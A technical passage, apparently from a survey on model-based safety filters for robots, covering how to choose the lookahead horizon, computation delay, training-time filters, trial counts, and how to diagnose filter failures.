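A car on an empty road may need a different horizon from one near a wall. In *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control*, Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to choose a horizon of 1 to 50 steps based on the current state. The training objective combined task performance, a penalty for violating a constraint and a small penalty for each planning step.

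They tested it on a pendulum on a cart and on a vehicle that followed a path around obstacles. The equations of motion were known exactly in both tasks, but the vehicle's information about obstacles became less accurate with distance. The best fixed horizon for the vehicle was 10 steps. With five, it tended to stop in front of large obstacles. Longer plans found better routes but were more sensitive to wrong obstacle positions. The learned policy's total cost was about 8% lower than the next best policy's with the vehicle and 4% lower with the pendulum, where most of the gain came from less computation. Training needed 10 to 25 minutes of driving data. The comparison used ten test episodes per task.

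Bøhn and colleagues do not resolve how a changing horizon affects stability. In a safety filter, the policy that chooses the horizon also adds a learned component that can fail in unfamiliar states. It may choose a short horizon where a longer one would have revealed the danger, and it learns about such mistakes only by running into obstacles. A fixed stopping rule, such as Infoprop's limit on disagreement, avoids that training.

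### Measuring the errors and choosing H

The worst-case errors in the bounds can't be measured, since no test visits every state. A builder can instead measure how the errors grow along typical and dangerous paths, using runs that played no part in training the model or the critic:

1. Record runs from the real system or a trusted simulator. Each starts with an action the nominal policy might propose and continues the way the filter assumes, for example with the recovery policy. Many should start near the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states. If the filter searches for plans, record what happens when the system follows the plans it selects.
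2. Start the model from the first state of each run, feed it the recorded actions and save the predicted state at every step up to the longest horizon worth considering.
3. Measure the model's effect at each step k by applying the critic to both the predicted and the real state. The difference between the two scores shows how much the prediction error matters to the filter. For a failure critic, choose a tolerance for that difference and count a run as mismatched when it first exceeds the tolerance, or when the model gets the failure label wrong. The share of runs that first mismatch at step k replaces $\varepsilon_m$.
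4. Measure the critic's own error by comparing its score at the real state with the rest of the run. For a safety value, use the worst margin that followed. For a failure critic, group states with similar scores and compare their average score with the average discounted outcome. A high percentile of the errors, such as the 95th, can replace $\varepsilon_v$, with a separate figure for each k.
5. Compute the filter's complete score for every H, including a version that applies the critic without any lookahead. Set the threshold separately for each H so that all versions reject the same share of safe actions, then compare how many dangerous actions each one accepts.
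6. Choose the shortest H whose result is not clearly worse than the best, and confirm it on new runs. The winner among many horizons may owe part of its lead to luck.

The errors from steps 3 and 4 help explain the result of step 5. If the critic's error stays level as k grows while the model's error rises, as it does for the car after seven steps, more lookahead won't help and the builder should improve the critic. If the model's error is already large after one or two steps, the builder should improve the model, and the critic alone may be the better filter until then.

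The number of runs limits what such a test can establish. If a filter accepts no dangerous action in 300 independent dangerous runs, its true miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. To show that the chance of a mismatch at a given step is below 0.5%, the builder needs about 600 runs without one. Successive steps of one run tend to go wrong together, so they don't count as separate tests. The builder also has to repeat the measurement after retraining either network, because the best horizon depends on both.

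## Computation and delay at each control step

The lookahead horizon that scores best on recorded runs may still take too long to compute for use on the robot. The robot keeps moving under its last action while the filter computes, so by the time the result arrives, the robot has left the state it was computed for.

### Counting the work

Checking one proposed action with a fixed continuation takes H model calls and one critic call. A search that samples K plans in each of N iterations takes K × N × H model calls and K × N critic calls. If the filter needs a prediction from every network in an ensemble model, as in the filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues, the number of model calls is multiplied by the size of the ensemble.

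The table compares three filters, with a horizon of five steps where there is a lookahead. The search uses 512 samples and three iterations.

| Filter | Model calls | Critic calls | Rounds that must run one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check of one plan | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Search | 7,680 | 1,536 | 18 |

With an ensemble of five networks, the search needs 38,400 model calls per control step, or almost two million per second at 50 steps per second. Yin and colleagues' planner, Neural Shield MPPI, could run on a laptop processor partly because it made only 450 model calls per plan.

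The samples within one iteration don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can advance all 512 together. The steps of a rollout must run in sequence because each needs the state that the previous one produced. The iterations must too, since each draws its samples around the result of the last. The search therefore takes 15 rounds of model calls and three of critic calls. If a round takes 1 ms however many samples it contains, the search takes 18 ms. Making the same 9,216 calls one at a time would take over nine seconds. Extra samples add little time until the processor is full, but every extra step or iteration adds to the delay.

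A robot with cameras also has to encode its images into a latent state before it can predict anything. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, timed this step for a filter that has no lookahead and takes its safety rule as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid a wine bottle. Encoding the images and the sentence took about 42 ms, while the critic and the recovery policy took less than 0.5 ms each. The total of 43 ms just fits into the 50 ms control step, but the tests ran on a data-centre graphics processor. A short lookahead can add little to an encoding time this long, since five latent predictions would take about 2 ms if each took as long as a critic call.

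In their main experiments, Tabbara and colleagues used a search that took about 220 ms per step, longer than a control step allows. It sampled 100 variations of the nominal action and 100 actions from the recovery policy, then chose the one closest to the nominal action among those the critic accepted. The simulator paused during the search, so the delay didn't affect the results. Calling the critic 200 times and the recovery policy 100 times in sequence would account for about 130 ms, so the program probably didn't process all the candidates as a batch. Using the recovery policy's action directly stays within the time limit and was about as safe on most tasks. But when the robot had to stack three blocks using images, its success rate was 33% without the search and 52% with it.

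### Shield-Loco and plans that arrive late

Shield-Loco, a filter for four-legged robots from June 2026, plans much more slowly than the robot acts. It protects a walking policy that receives a target position for each foot and sends commands to the joints 50 times a second. The filter changes the foot positions and leaves the joints to the policy:

1. It simulates the nominal foot positions and passes them through if it predicts no violation.
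2. Otherwise, it takes its previous plan, shifts it forward by one step and samples variations of it.
3. It moves any sampled position that is on an obstacle, or less than 8 cm from one, to free ground.
4. It simulates the samples, scores them, combines the best into a new plan and repeats the search, usually three times.
5. It sends the first foot positions of the final plan to the policy, which has kept walking in the meantime.

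Shield-Loco's lookahead model is a full physics simulator, not a learned network. A learned value function scores the end of each rollout, but it estimates the planner's future return, so it is a task value rather than a safety critic. Adding it kept the robot closer to the nominal foot positions but hardly changed the number of violations. Shield-Loco is therefore better evidence about the computation and delay that planning adds than about the benefit of a critic.

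The tests used three search methods in simulation: MPPI, CEM and replica exchange, which runs 20 searches with different amounts of randomness and lets them swap results. The table shows what happened when the number of iterations rose from three to six, averaged over ten random seeds:

| Search method | Planning time | Violations in the plans | Violations by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 220 → 570 ms | 8.1 → 8.4 | 33.8 → 50.8 |
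| CEM | 201 → 561 ms | 9.7 → 8.2 | 29.7 → 49.2 |
| Replica exchange | 259 → 639 ms | 9.1 → 6.5 | 28.6 → 45.8 |

With more computation, the plans were about as safe or safer, but the robot had many more violations. Longer horizons had a similar effect. With MPPI, increasing the horizon from four steps to eight raised the planning time from 211 to 605 ms and the robot's violations from 30.9 to 42.5. The other two methods also had about 10 more violations at eight steps than at four.

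Some of the violation counts are probably copying errors, because several recur with exactly the same spread under different settings. For example, MPPI has 30.9 ± 5.2 violations with one iteration, with a four-step horizon and with 256 samples, although the planning times show that these were separate tests. The counts for six iterations don't recur, however, and all three methods show the same increase.

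The likely reason is that slower planning keeps older plans in use. A plan that takes 211 ms to compute is already 211 ms old when it takes effect, and 0.42 s old when the next one replaces it. When planning takes 605 ms, a plan is 1.2 s old by the time it is replaced. The 30 or so violations that remained even with fast planning have other causes. Most happened when a leg hit something while swinging forward or when the policy took extra steps, and the filter checks for neither.

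Doubling MPPI's samples from 256 to 512 raised the planning time from 143 to 171 ms, while doubling the iterations or the horizon more than doubled the planning time.

On a real Unitree Go2 robot, connected by cable to an external computer, planning took about 200 ms with a six-step horizon and 400 ms with eight. The walking policy therefore acted 10 to 20 times for every new plan. All the runs succeeded, and the robot stayed upright because the policy could keep its balance without waiting for the planner. Most systems in earlier sections don't split the work this way, and a 400 ms delay would be too long if the filter were the only thing that could make a car brake.

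### Delay as a third error

If the filter scores an action as though it took effect immediately, delay adds a third error to those of the model and the critic. When a car coasts at 10 m/s while its filter computes, its safety value falls by 1 cm every millisecond.

The previous section's example had a critic that was most optimistic at high speed and a model that slightly overestimated the brakes. The next table adds the distance lost to delay, if each predicted step takes 5 or 10 ms to compute:

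| Horizon | Model and critic error | Total error at 5 ms per step | Total error at 10 ms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 m | 0.85 m | 0.90 m |
| 3 | 0.62 m | 0.77 m | 0.92 m |
| 5 | 0.42 m | 0.67 m | 0.92 m |
| 7 | 0.30 m | 0.65 m | 1.00 m |
| 12 | 0.41 m | 1.01 m | 1.61 m |

When each lookahead step takes 5 ms to compute, a horizon of seven steps is still best. At 10 ms per step, one step is best, because the car travels so far during a longer computation that the delay outweighs the benefit of looking further ahead. The best horizon therefore depends on the computer as well as the networks, and has to be chosen again if the filter moves to a slower processor.

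The filter can correct for a known delay by starting its lookahead from a later state. It predicts where the system will be when the new action takes effect, using the actions already on their way, and scores the proposal from there. This removes the error, but the car can still lose braking time during the computation. If it coasts through a 0.1 s computation at 10.5 m from the wall, it will crash however accurate the prediction is, so the action already in force has to be safe for as long as the next computation takes.

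*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, makes the general point that guarantees proved for continuous time do not automatically hold when a controller samples the state or acts late. It adds that a filter must switch early enough to allow for sensing and switching delays.

Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, work out how much room a delay requires. Their filter has a known linear model and a barrier function designed by hand, with no learned parts. At each moment, the current action satisfies the barrier condition with some slack. Let T be the computing time, a the fastest rate at which the slack of the action in force can shrink, and b the same for the action being computed. Two requirements follow:

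- When a computation starts, the action in force needs a slack of at least aT, so that it stays safe until the new one arrives.
- The new action needs a slack of more than (a + b)T when the filter computes it. It can lose bT before it takes effect, and it must then have aT left for the next computation.

The test simulated a spacecraft approaching a target, with a = b = 0.134 and a computing time T of 0.05 s. The required slack is (a + b)T = 0.0134, plus a small buffer. In the least favourable safe state, the best action gives a slack of 0.0163. If computing took longer than about 0.061 s, (a + b)T would exceed 0.0163, and no setting would satisfy the conditions of the proof.

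A filter that ignored the delay broke the barrier condition for a time, although the spacecraft didn't leave the safe set in that run. The filters with extra slack never broke it. Ogri and colleagues also avoided most computations by starting one only when the slack ran low or the current action had strayed too far from the nominal one. Over 120 s, this took 142 computations, only four of them for safety, compared with 2,401 at fixed intervals. They note that the saving is specific to this trajectory and their settings.

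With a learned model and critic, nobody knows a and b exactly. A builder can estimate them from how fast the critic's score falls in recorded runs, but the rates may be higher in situations the recordings don't include.

### Reducing the work at run time

The simplest way to reduce computation is to search only when the proposed action fails a quick check, as Shield-Loco does. This reduces the average time per step but not the maximum. Suppose a check takes 5 ms, a search takes 90 ms, and one proposal in 20 fails the check. The average is 9.5 ms, but the filter takes 95 ms whenever it detects danger, and the builder has to allow for that delay. The filter can apply a fast recovery action while the search runs.

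MPPI and Shield-Loco also save iterations by starting from the shifted previous plan, which is usually still nearly right. This warm start helps less when a new obstacle appears, because the samples then cluster around the blocked route.

The shifted plan can also serve as a fallback, as in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026). A network proposes a complete new plan, and a filter checks it against the constraints and a limit on its cost. If the new plan fails, the system follows the old one. Shifting the old plan took 0.08 to 0.13 ms, while a conventional solver that replanned from scratch took 5.7 to 39 ms, with longer horizons taking more time. The network's plans violated constraints in 0.6 to 7.0% of episodes when used without the filter. Adding the filter eliminated violations under normal conditions.

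With a strict cost limit, the system used only 4.4% of the network's proposals for a robot arm and followed old plans almost all the time, so the network's speed saved little. An adjustable tolerance raised the share of proposals used to 97.1%.

A third option is to run the search in parallel with the controller and use each plan when it is ready. Shield-Loco shows both the benefit and the risk of this approach. A plan may become unsafe before it is used, so the filter can first simulate its remaining steps again from the latest measured state. This check takes at most H model calls and one critic call, far fewer than a new search. If the plan fails, the filter can switch to the recovery policy.

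### Moving the lookahead into training

A builder can avoid these delays by using the model only in training. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that MPC may require too much computation to control robots in real time. Their method, SMBPO, trains an ensemble of dynamics models and uses it to roll the policy forward 10 steps from recorded states. The policy then learns from both the real and the predicted experience. SMBPO does not filter the policy's actions, so the policy itself has to learn to avoid danger.

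It learns this through a penalty. In the modified task, an unsafe state is permanent and costs C at every later step. Suppose that failure always comes within n steps once it is unavoidable, and that rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An unsafe action can then earn at most $r_{\max}$ for n steps before paying C forever, while a safe one can earn at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe action has the higher value whenever

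$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{n}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 if failure comes within 10 steps, and 1.73 if it can take 100. If the values are exact, this penalty also makes $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ a valid threshold, because every safe action is worth at least that much and every unsafe action is worth less. This is not true of an ordinary task value. But the builder has to know n, the maximum number of steps before failure, and errors in a learned value can eliminate the difference between safe and unsafe actions.

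Thomas and colleagues prove a safety result for imperfect models. It requires that the dynamics be deterministic, that the model predict a set that always contains the real next state, and that training assume the worst state in that set. It covers only states where some action still scores well enough under that assumption. The proof doesn't cover their practical version, which averages over the ensemble because assuming the worst case seemed to make exploration too cautious.

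SMBPO was tested on four simulated robots. Three had to run without falling over, and the fourth had to run without its head touching the ground. Its returns were similar to or better than those of several methods without a dynamics model, including a version of Recovery RL, and it had a fraction of their violations. Without the penalty for violations, the same learning method learned about as fast but failed more often. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning. A training run took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

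Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, explain how Dyna-SAuR trains a separate filter entirely inside the model. Its filter network reads the current state and outputs a vector u with a length between 0 and 1. This vector divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones. An action a is allowed if

$$w^{\top}a \ge b, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad b = (2\|u\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1$$

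The direction of u determines which side is allowed, and its length determines how much is forbidden. Suppose the action is a force on a cart between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). If u = 0.75, then w = 1 and b = 0.5, so the filter allows only forces of at least 0.5. If u = 0.1, it forbids only forces below −0.8. When the nominal policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter uses the nearest allowed one.

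In training, the network receives a reward for each predicted step without a failure or an unreliable prediction, and a large penalty otherwise. A smaller penalty on the length of u discourages needless restrictions. After each round of practice by the nominal policy, the method trains a new filter from scratch. When Eisele and colleagues had the network output w and b directly, it didn't learn a reliable filter.

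The experiments ran Dyna-SAuR with ten random seeds on a cart that had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track, and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed on the cart task, and it reduced failures a hundredfold relative to every other method on both tasks. Its return was the highest among the safety methods on the cart task and about equal to the best of them on Walker. A model-based method without safety measures had a higher return on both tasks.

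The failure counts exclude Dyna-SAuR's initial data, which was collected without safety constraints and came to 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for Walker. The comparison is fair because the other methods had equally long uncounted starts, but anyone using the method on a real robot would still have to get that data. Training one filter took about 40 minutes for the cart and seven hours for Walker, and each round of the method needs at least one new filter.

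The finished filter is very fast. For Walker, one pass through the network needs about 71,000 multiplications, followed by a small calculation to find the nearest allowed action. However, the filter separates allowed actions from forbidden ones with a single line, so it can't allow a car to swerve left or right around an obstacle while forbidding it to drive straight on.

Without a model at run time, a filter also loses the ability to adapt. A lookahead can include a new obstacle as soon as it appears on the robot's map, because the filter computes the margin at every predicted state. A trained filter can respond only if its inputs describe the obstacle and its training included similar ones. It also can't detect that the ground has become slippery by comparing predictions with new observations, as Cao and Bansal's filter can. Dyna-SAuR uses the ensemble's disagreement only inside the model,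 so if a push sends the robot into an unfamiliar state, the network still outputs a dividing line, with no warning that it may be wrong.

A builder can recover part of this with little computation by running the model for one step alongside the trained filter. With an ensemble of seven networks, as in Dyna-SAuR, this takes seven model calls per control step, which can run in parallel. Disagreement between the networks and the prediction error at the next observation can then trigger a slower, more cautious mode, so the controller doesn't need to run a search at every step.

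## Testing the filter and recognising its failures

A filter with both a model and a critic takes more work to build and more computation to run than a filter with only one of them. Tests therefore need to show that the combination prevents failures that neither part prevents alone, and that the robot can still do its job.

### Running four versions of the filter

The basic experiment runs the same nominal policy on the same task in four ways:

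- With no filter, to measure how often the policy fails by itself.
- With the critic alone, applied directly to the proposed action.
- With the lookahead alone, which checks the predicted margins but has no critic at the end.
- With the lookahead and the critic together.

The two versions with a lookahead should run at several horizons, such as 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Jordana and colleagues tested their task planner similarly, running 1,000 simulations from random starting states and using the learned policy alone as horizon zero. The networks should stay the same across horizons. Younger trained a separate world model for each horizon in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), and notes that the effect of the horizon can't be separated from that of the model.

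As when choosing the horizon, the builder needs to set each version's threshold separately so that all versions refuse the same share of safe actions. The builder can also plot failures against refusals over a range of thresholds.

The versions should also get the same computing time per control step. Younger compared an optimisation-based planner with the sampling planners MPPI and CEM on two simulated navigation tasks. All of them used a learned world model, a learned safety condition at every step and a task value at the end. To match the computing time of the slower optimisation-based planner, the samplers drew 65,536 plans per round instead of 512. The extra plans did not make them safer on the easier task. CEM's violation rate went from 18% to 26% and MPPI's from 23% to 24%, although with 120 episodes each, these changes could be due to chance. A fair test therefore includes each version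 at a setting that uses less computing time as well as one that uses all the available time.

For every run, the builder should record:

- Failures, and separately the runs that neither failed nor finished. Cao and Bansal count these as incomplete, which exposes a filter that stays safe by stalling.
- Interventions, as the share of steps changed and the size of the changes.
- Refused safe actions. In a simulator, the builder can save the state at each refusal, try the refused action followed by the recovery policy, and check whether the system fails.
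- Task success.
- Time per step, including the slowest steps. Cao and Bansal's filter averaged 40 ms on the real arm and the three older ones 17 to 18 ms, all within the 67 ms control step.

How a filter intervenes needs its own test. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) describes a filter for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of actions. The filter used the simulator as an exact model and had no critic. If the policy's first sequence broke a safety limit in simulation, the filter simulated 15 alternatives from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 were unsafe, it also tried two short motions that lift the arm. On the LIBERO-10 simulated tasks, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0% for one policy, while task success fell from 88% to 83%.

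Removing the lifting motions lowered the share of safe episodes by 9.5 percentage points. A simpler filter came within 3.5 points of the full one. It tried the lifting motions as soon as the first sequence looked unsafe, without ranking the alternatives. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing one proposal with two simple motions. The full filter was also far too slow for the robot, which needed a new decision every 0.25 s. When the first sequence was unsafe, the filter took 5 to 8 s on average.

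### Pairing the runs

Each version should start from the same positions with the same random noise, so that the builder can count the episodes the filter rescued and those it broke. Bolla's filter made 50 of 200 LIBERO-10 episodes safe and three unsafe. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of count for a filter that helps a robot finish its task rather than stay safe. Over 300 pairs of episodes on each of ten tasks, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%, so the filter rescued about 267 more episodes than it broke.

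Only the pairs with different outcomes show which version is better. Suppose eight episodes succeed only with the filter and two succeed only without it. Ten fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the filter helps, whether the test had 50 pairs or 5,000.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a filter's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the builder needs this chance to be at most 5%:

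$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A single failure raises the required number by more than half:

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The builder has to fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials after each failure until the total looks good enough raises the chance of a false claim above 5%. Zhang and colleagues report two unsafe episodes in 4,096 for FAITH, which by the same calculation supports a failure rate below about 0.16% in that simulated task.

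Telling two filters apart takes many more trials than testing one. A builder needs about 2,300 unpaired episodes per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%. Even large differences can be uncertain. In Younger's main comparison, the optimisation-based planner violated the constraint in 21% of 240 episodes and each time-matched sampler in 25%. The 95% interval for the planner's difference from MPPI ran from 9 percentage points fewer violations to 1.5 points more. When Younger pooled the results from all six world models trained for the shortest horizon, the difference almost disappeared.

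Easy trials can make a filter look better than it is. If only one episode in 50 leads to a dangerous state, 300 ordinary episodes contain about six dangerous ones. A filter that handles all six could still miss up to 39% of dangers. The builder therefore needs ordinary episodes to estimate how often the robot will fail in use, and episodes that start near the boundary of the recoverable states to estimate how often the filter misses a danger.

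### Critic-only filters against lookahead filters

Few direct comparisons exist under learned dynamics, and none of the studies described so far runs all four versions at equal computing time. Tabbara and colleagues came closest, comparing a critic alone with a one-step lookahead across six vision networks on three simulated tasks. The two filters in each pair used the same vision network, critic, recovery policy and 50 starting states.

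Lookahead gave fewer violations in 10 of the 18 pairs, about what would be expected by chance. It helped more with task success. When the humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl, the average success rate over the six networks was 45% with lookahead, 22% with the critic alone and 36% without a filter.

These results are hard to interpret because Tabbara and colleagues did not report how often the filters intervened or set their thresholds to be equally strict. In a task where a car had to reach a goal among hazards, one lookahead filter had 60.4 violations per episode and a success rate of 98%. Without a filter, there were 61.1 violations per episode and the success rate was 100%, so this filter probably hardly intervened. Another lookahead filter reduced violations to 35.6 per episode, but the car never reached the goal.

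Tabbara and colleagues also retrained the vision networks together with the critic. This made the existing world models unusable, because they had learned to predict the old latent states. The retrained critics without lookahead had fewer violations than the original critics with lookahead in 13 of the 18 pairs. A builder with a limited budget may therefore gain more by training the vision network for safety than by adding a one-step prediction, although most of the retrained filters reached the goal less often on the car task.

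None of the other comparisons includes a learned lookahead combined with a critic. Li and colleagues did not test the two together, and Oh and colleagues and Ju and colleagues used a simulator instead of a learned model.

Bolla tested critics and learned models on recorded decisions and found a weakness that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a more dangerous score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across all test decisions, five critics that took the candidate action as an input scored between 0.778 and 0.864. A sixth critic, given only the state, also scored 0.864. The high scores therefore came from recognising dangerous situations rather than dangerous actions.

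When the five critics ranked 16 candidate actions in the same situation, they scored only 0.551 to 0.560. A learned dynamics model reached 0.571, and a latent world model stayed near 0.45. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both safe and unsafe candidates, so more such examples might help. A builder whose filter searches for a replacement action should measure ranking within single states, because a critic that detects nearly every danger can still rank an unsafe replacement above a safe one.

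### How many safe actions the latent state costs

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026) uses recorded data to calculate the overlap, which is the minimum share of safe actions that a latent state forces a filter to refuse. Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so the method puts similar latent states into 100 groups and similar actions into nine. Each combination of a latent group and an action group is a cell.

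Suppose a filter makes one decision per cell and must accept no recorded unsafe action. It then has to refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions in that cell. If cell j holds $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe actions, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum, so no better bound exists for filters of this kind. For example, if three cells hold 50, 40 and 10 safe actions and 0, 1 and 30 unsafe ones, the overlap is 50%. The single unsafe action in the second cell makes the filter refuse 40 safe ones.

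The overlap depends on the size of the cells. For one latent state in the experiment, it was about 53% with 50 latent groups, 45% with 100 and 37% with 200. A trained critic can also make different decisions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap indicates. The measure is most useful for comparing latent states with the same number of groups.

The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block stood at a random place, visible only in the camera images. An action consisted of five pushes, and if the filter refused it, the ball braked. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. The paper compares three designs:

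- An ordinary world model, trained without safety labels, with a safety classifier on top of its latent state.
- The same world model with prediction of the safety labels added to its training.
- The ordinary world model for planning, and beside it a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

All three used the same kind of classifier. Conformal calibration set each threshold so that the filter had at most a 2% chance of accepting a new unsafe action. With 598 held-out unsafe actions, this put the threshold at the 11th-lowest danger score.

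| | Ordinary world model | Labels added to training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The last row comes from 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair had the same ball and action and differed only in the block's position, which made the action unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. The ordinary world model received images of the block, but its latent state contained almost no information about it.

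The 2% limit didn't reveal this problem because it covers all unsafe actions together, and most of them involved walls, which the filter could avoid by using only the ball's position. A builder should calculate the miss rate separately for each kind of hazard.

The next test ran a planner with each filter for 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them, which are the basis for the first two columns:

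| Filter | Reached goal | Stopped before goal | Touched wall | Touched block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Given the exact state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Ordinary world model | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels added to training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The encoder prevented most contacts, though it allowed more wall contacts than the other filters. The comparison is not perfectly even because, in this test, the separate encoder used the classifier trained with it, which rejected 19.4% of safe actions in the recorded data, not 16.1%. The calibration data also came from random actions, so the 2% limit doesn't cover the actions a planner proposes. All results come from one maze and one world model.

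A classifier can refuse safe actions even when it has all the relevant information. One that was given the exact state, including the block's position, refused 25.9% of safe actions in the recorded data, more than the classifier that used the separate encoder. It apparently learned to use its input less well.

The separate encoder is also harder to combine with a lookahead, because it takes real camera images as input and the world model predicts only its own latent states. To score a predicted state, the builder would have to generate images from the predictions or train a second model that predicts the safety encoder's latent state.

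### Finding the cause of a failure

After a failure, the builder should first check whether the filter had detected the danger. In Younger's tests, 93 to 98% of each planner's violations came soon after a plan that the learned safety condition had marked as unsafe. The system had no fallback for when this happened, so a more accurate critic would have prevented few of these failures.

If there was no warning, the builder can replace the predicted states with the recorded ones to find the error. Suppose the braking car has hit the wall after its filter let it coast at 10.5 m. The recordings show that after one step of coasting and four of braking, the car was at 5.9 m and moving at 8 m/s, so the true safety value was −0.5 m. Three cases are possible:

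- The model predicted this state correctly, but the critic gave it a score of +0.1 m. The critic is at fault.
- The model predicted 5.98 m and 7.6 m/s, and the critic's score was +0.2 m. Given the real state, the critic returns −0.5 m. The model is at fault.
- The model made the same wrong prediction, and the critic returns +0.57 m even for the real state. This happens if the critic was trained inside a model with brakes of 6 m/s². The builder has to correct the model first and then retrain the critic.

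The table extends this method to the other common causes:

| Cause | Symptom | Measurement that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic too optimistic at unfamiliar end states | The filter accepts fatal actions although the predicted states are accurate | The critic's score stays too high when it receives the real end state |
| Biased model | The system repeatedly ends up on the same side of the prediction | The model's path departs from the recording even with the executed actions as input, and an accurate critic gives the right score at the real state |
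| Planner exploiting model or critic errors | Chosen plans turn out worse than predicted, especially after a larger search | The gap between predicted and real outcomes is much larger for chosen plans than for random plans from the same states |
| Latent state hides the hazard | Failures involve one kind of hazard, and retraining the critic doesn't help | Moving only the hazard leaves the latent state almost unchanged |
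| Threshold too strict | Many interventions and unfinished tasks | Most refused actions prove safe, and a looser threshold accepts them without more failures |
| Plan badly tracked | The plan respects the limits, but the robot doesn't | The executed actions or positions differ from the plan, while the model is accurate for the actions actually executed |

A model can be biased even when ensemble disagreement is low, as Cao and Bansal's slippery patch showed. An error in the starting state can look like model bias. When Bolla introduced a median error of 3.18 mm into the simulator's exact object positions, the filter lost 70% of its safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Restarting the model from the true state separates the two causes, because a biased model will still predict the wrong path.

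Exploitation of the model depends on the search, so a test on random or nominal actions may not reveal it. Younger checked for it by subtracting each planner's actual return from its predicted return. At the shortest horizon, every planner overestimated its return by about 2.05 to 2.19, so the optimisation-based search did not seem to exploit the model more than sampling did. The equivalent check for a safety filter compares the predicted score with the worst margin that followed.

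Comparing pairs of scenes is the clearest test for a hidden hazard. In the maze, moving the block changed the ordinary world model's latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between different scenes. With the separate encoder, the change was 88% of that distance. If the latent states differ clearly but the critic's scores don't, the critic has failed to use information that the latent states contain.

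A threshold that is too strict can also cause failures. On Younger's harder task, the violation rate fell from 37% to 13% when the required distance from hazards rose from zero to 0.1 or 0.2 m. At 0.5 m, it rose to 43%, because the planner often had no acceptable plan left. Its optimiser could not find a safe plan nearby on 26% of steps, whereas this never happened when the required distance was zero. Making the threshold even stricter in response to these failures would probably make them worse.

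When the robot tracks a plan badly, the recordings should include the planned action, the command sent to the motors and the resulting motion, each with a timestamp. If the command differs from the plan, the plan may have arrived too late, as probably happened with Shield-Loco, or another controller may have changed it. If the command matches the plan but the motion doesn't, the robot's low-level controller is not following the command, and the filter needs either a model of that controller or a safety margin for its tracking error.
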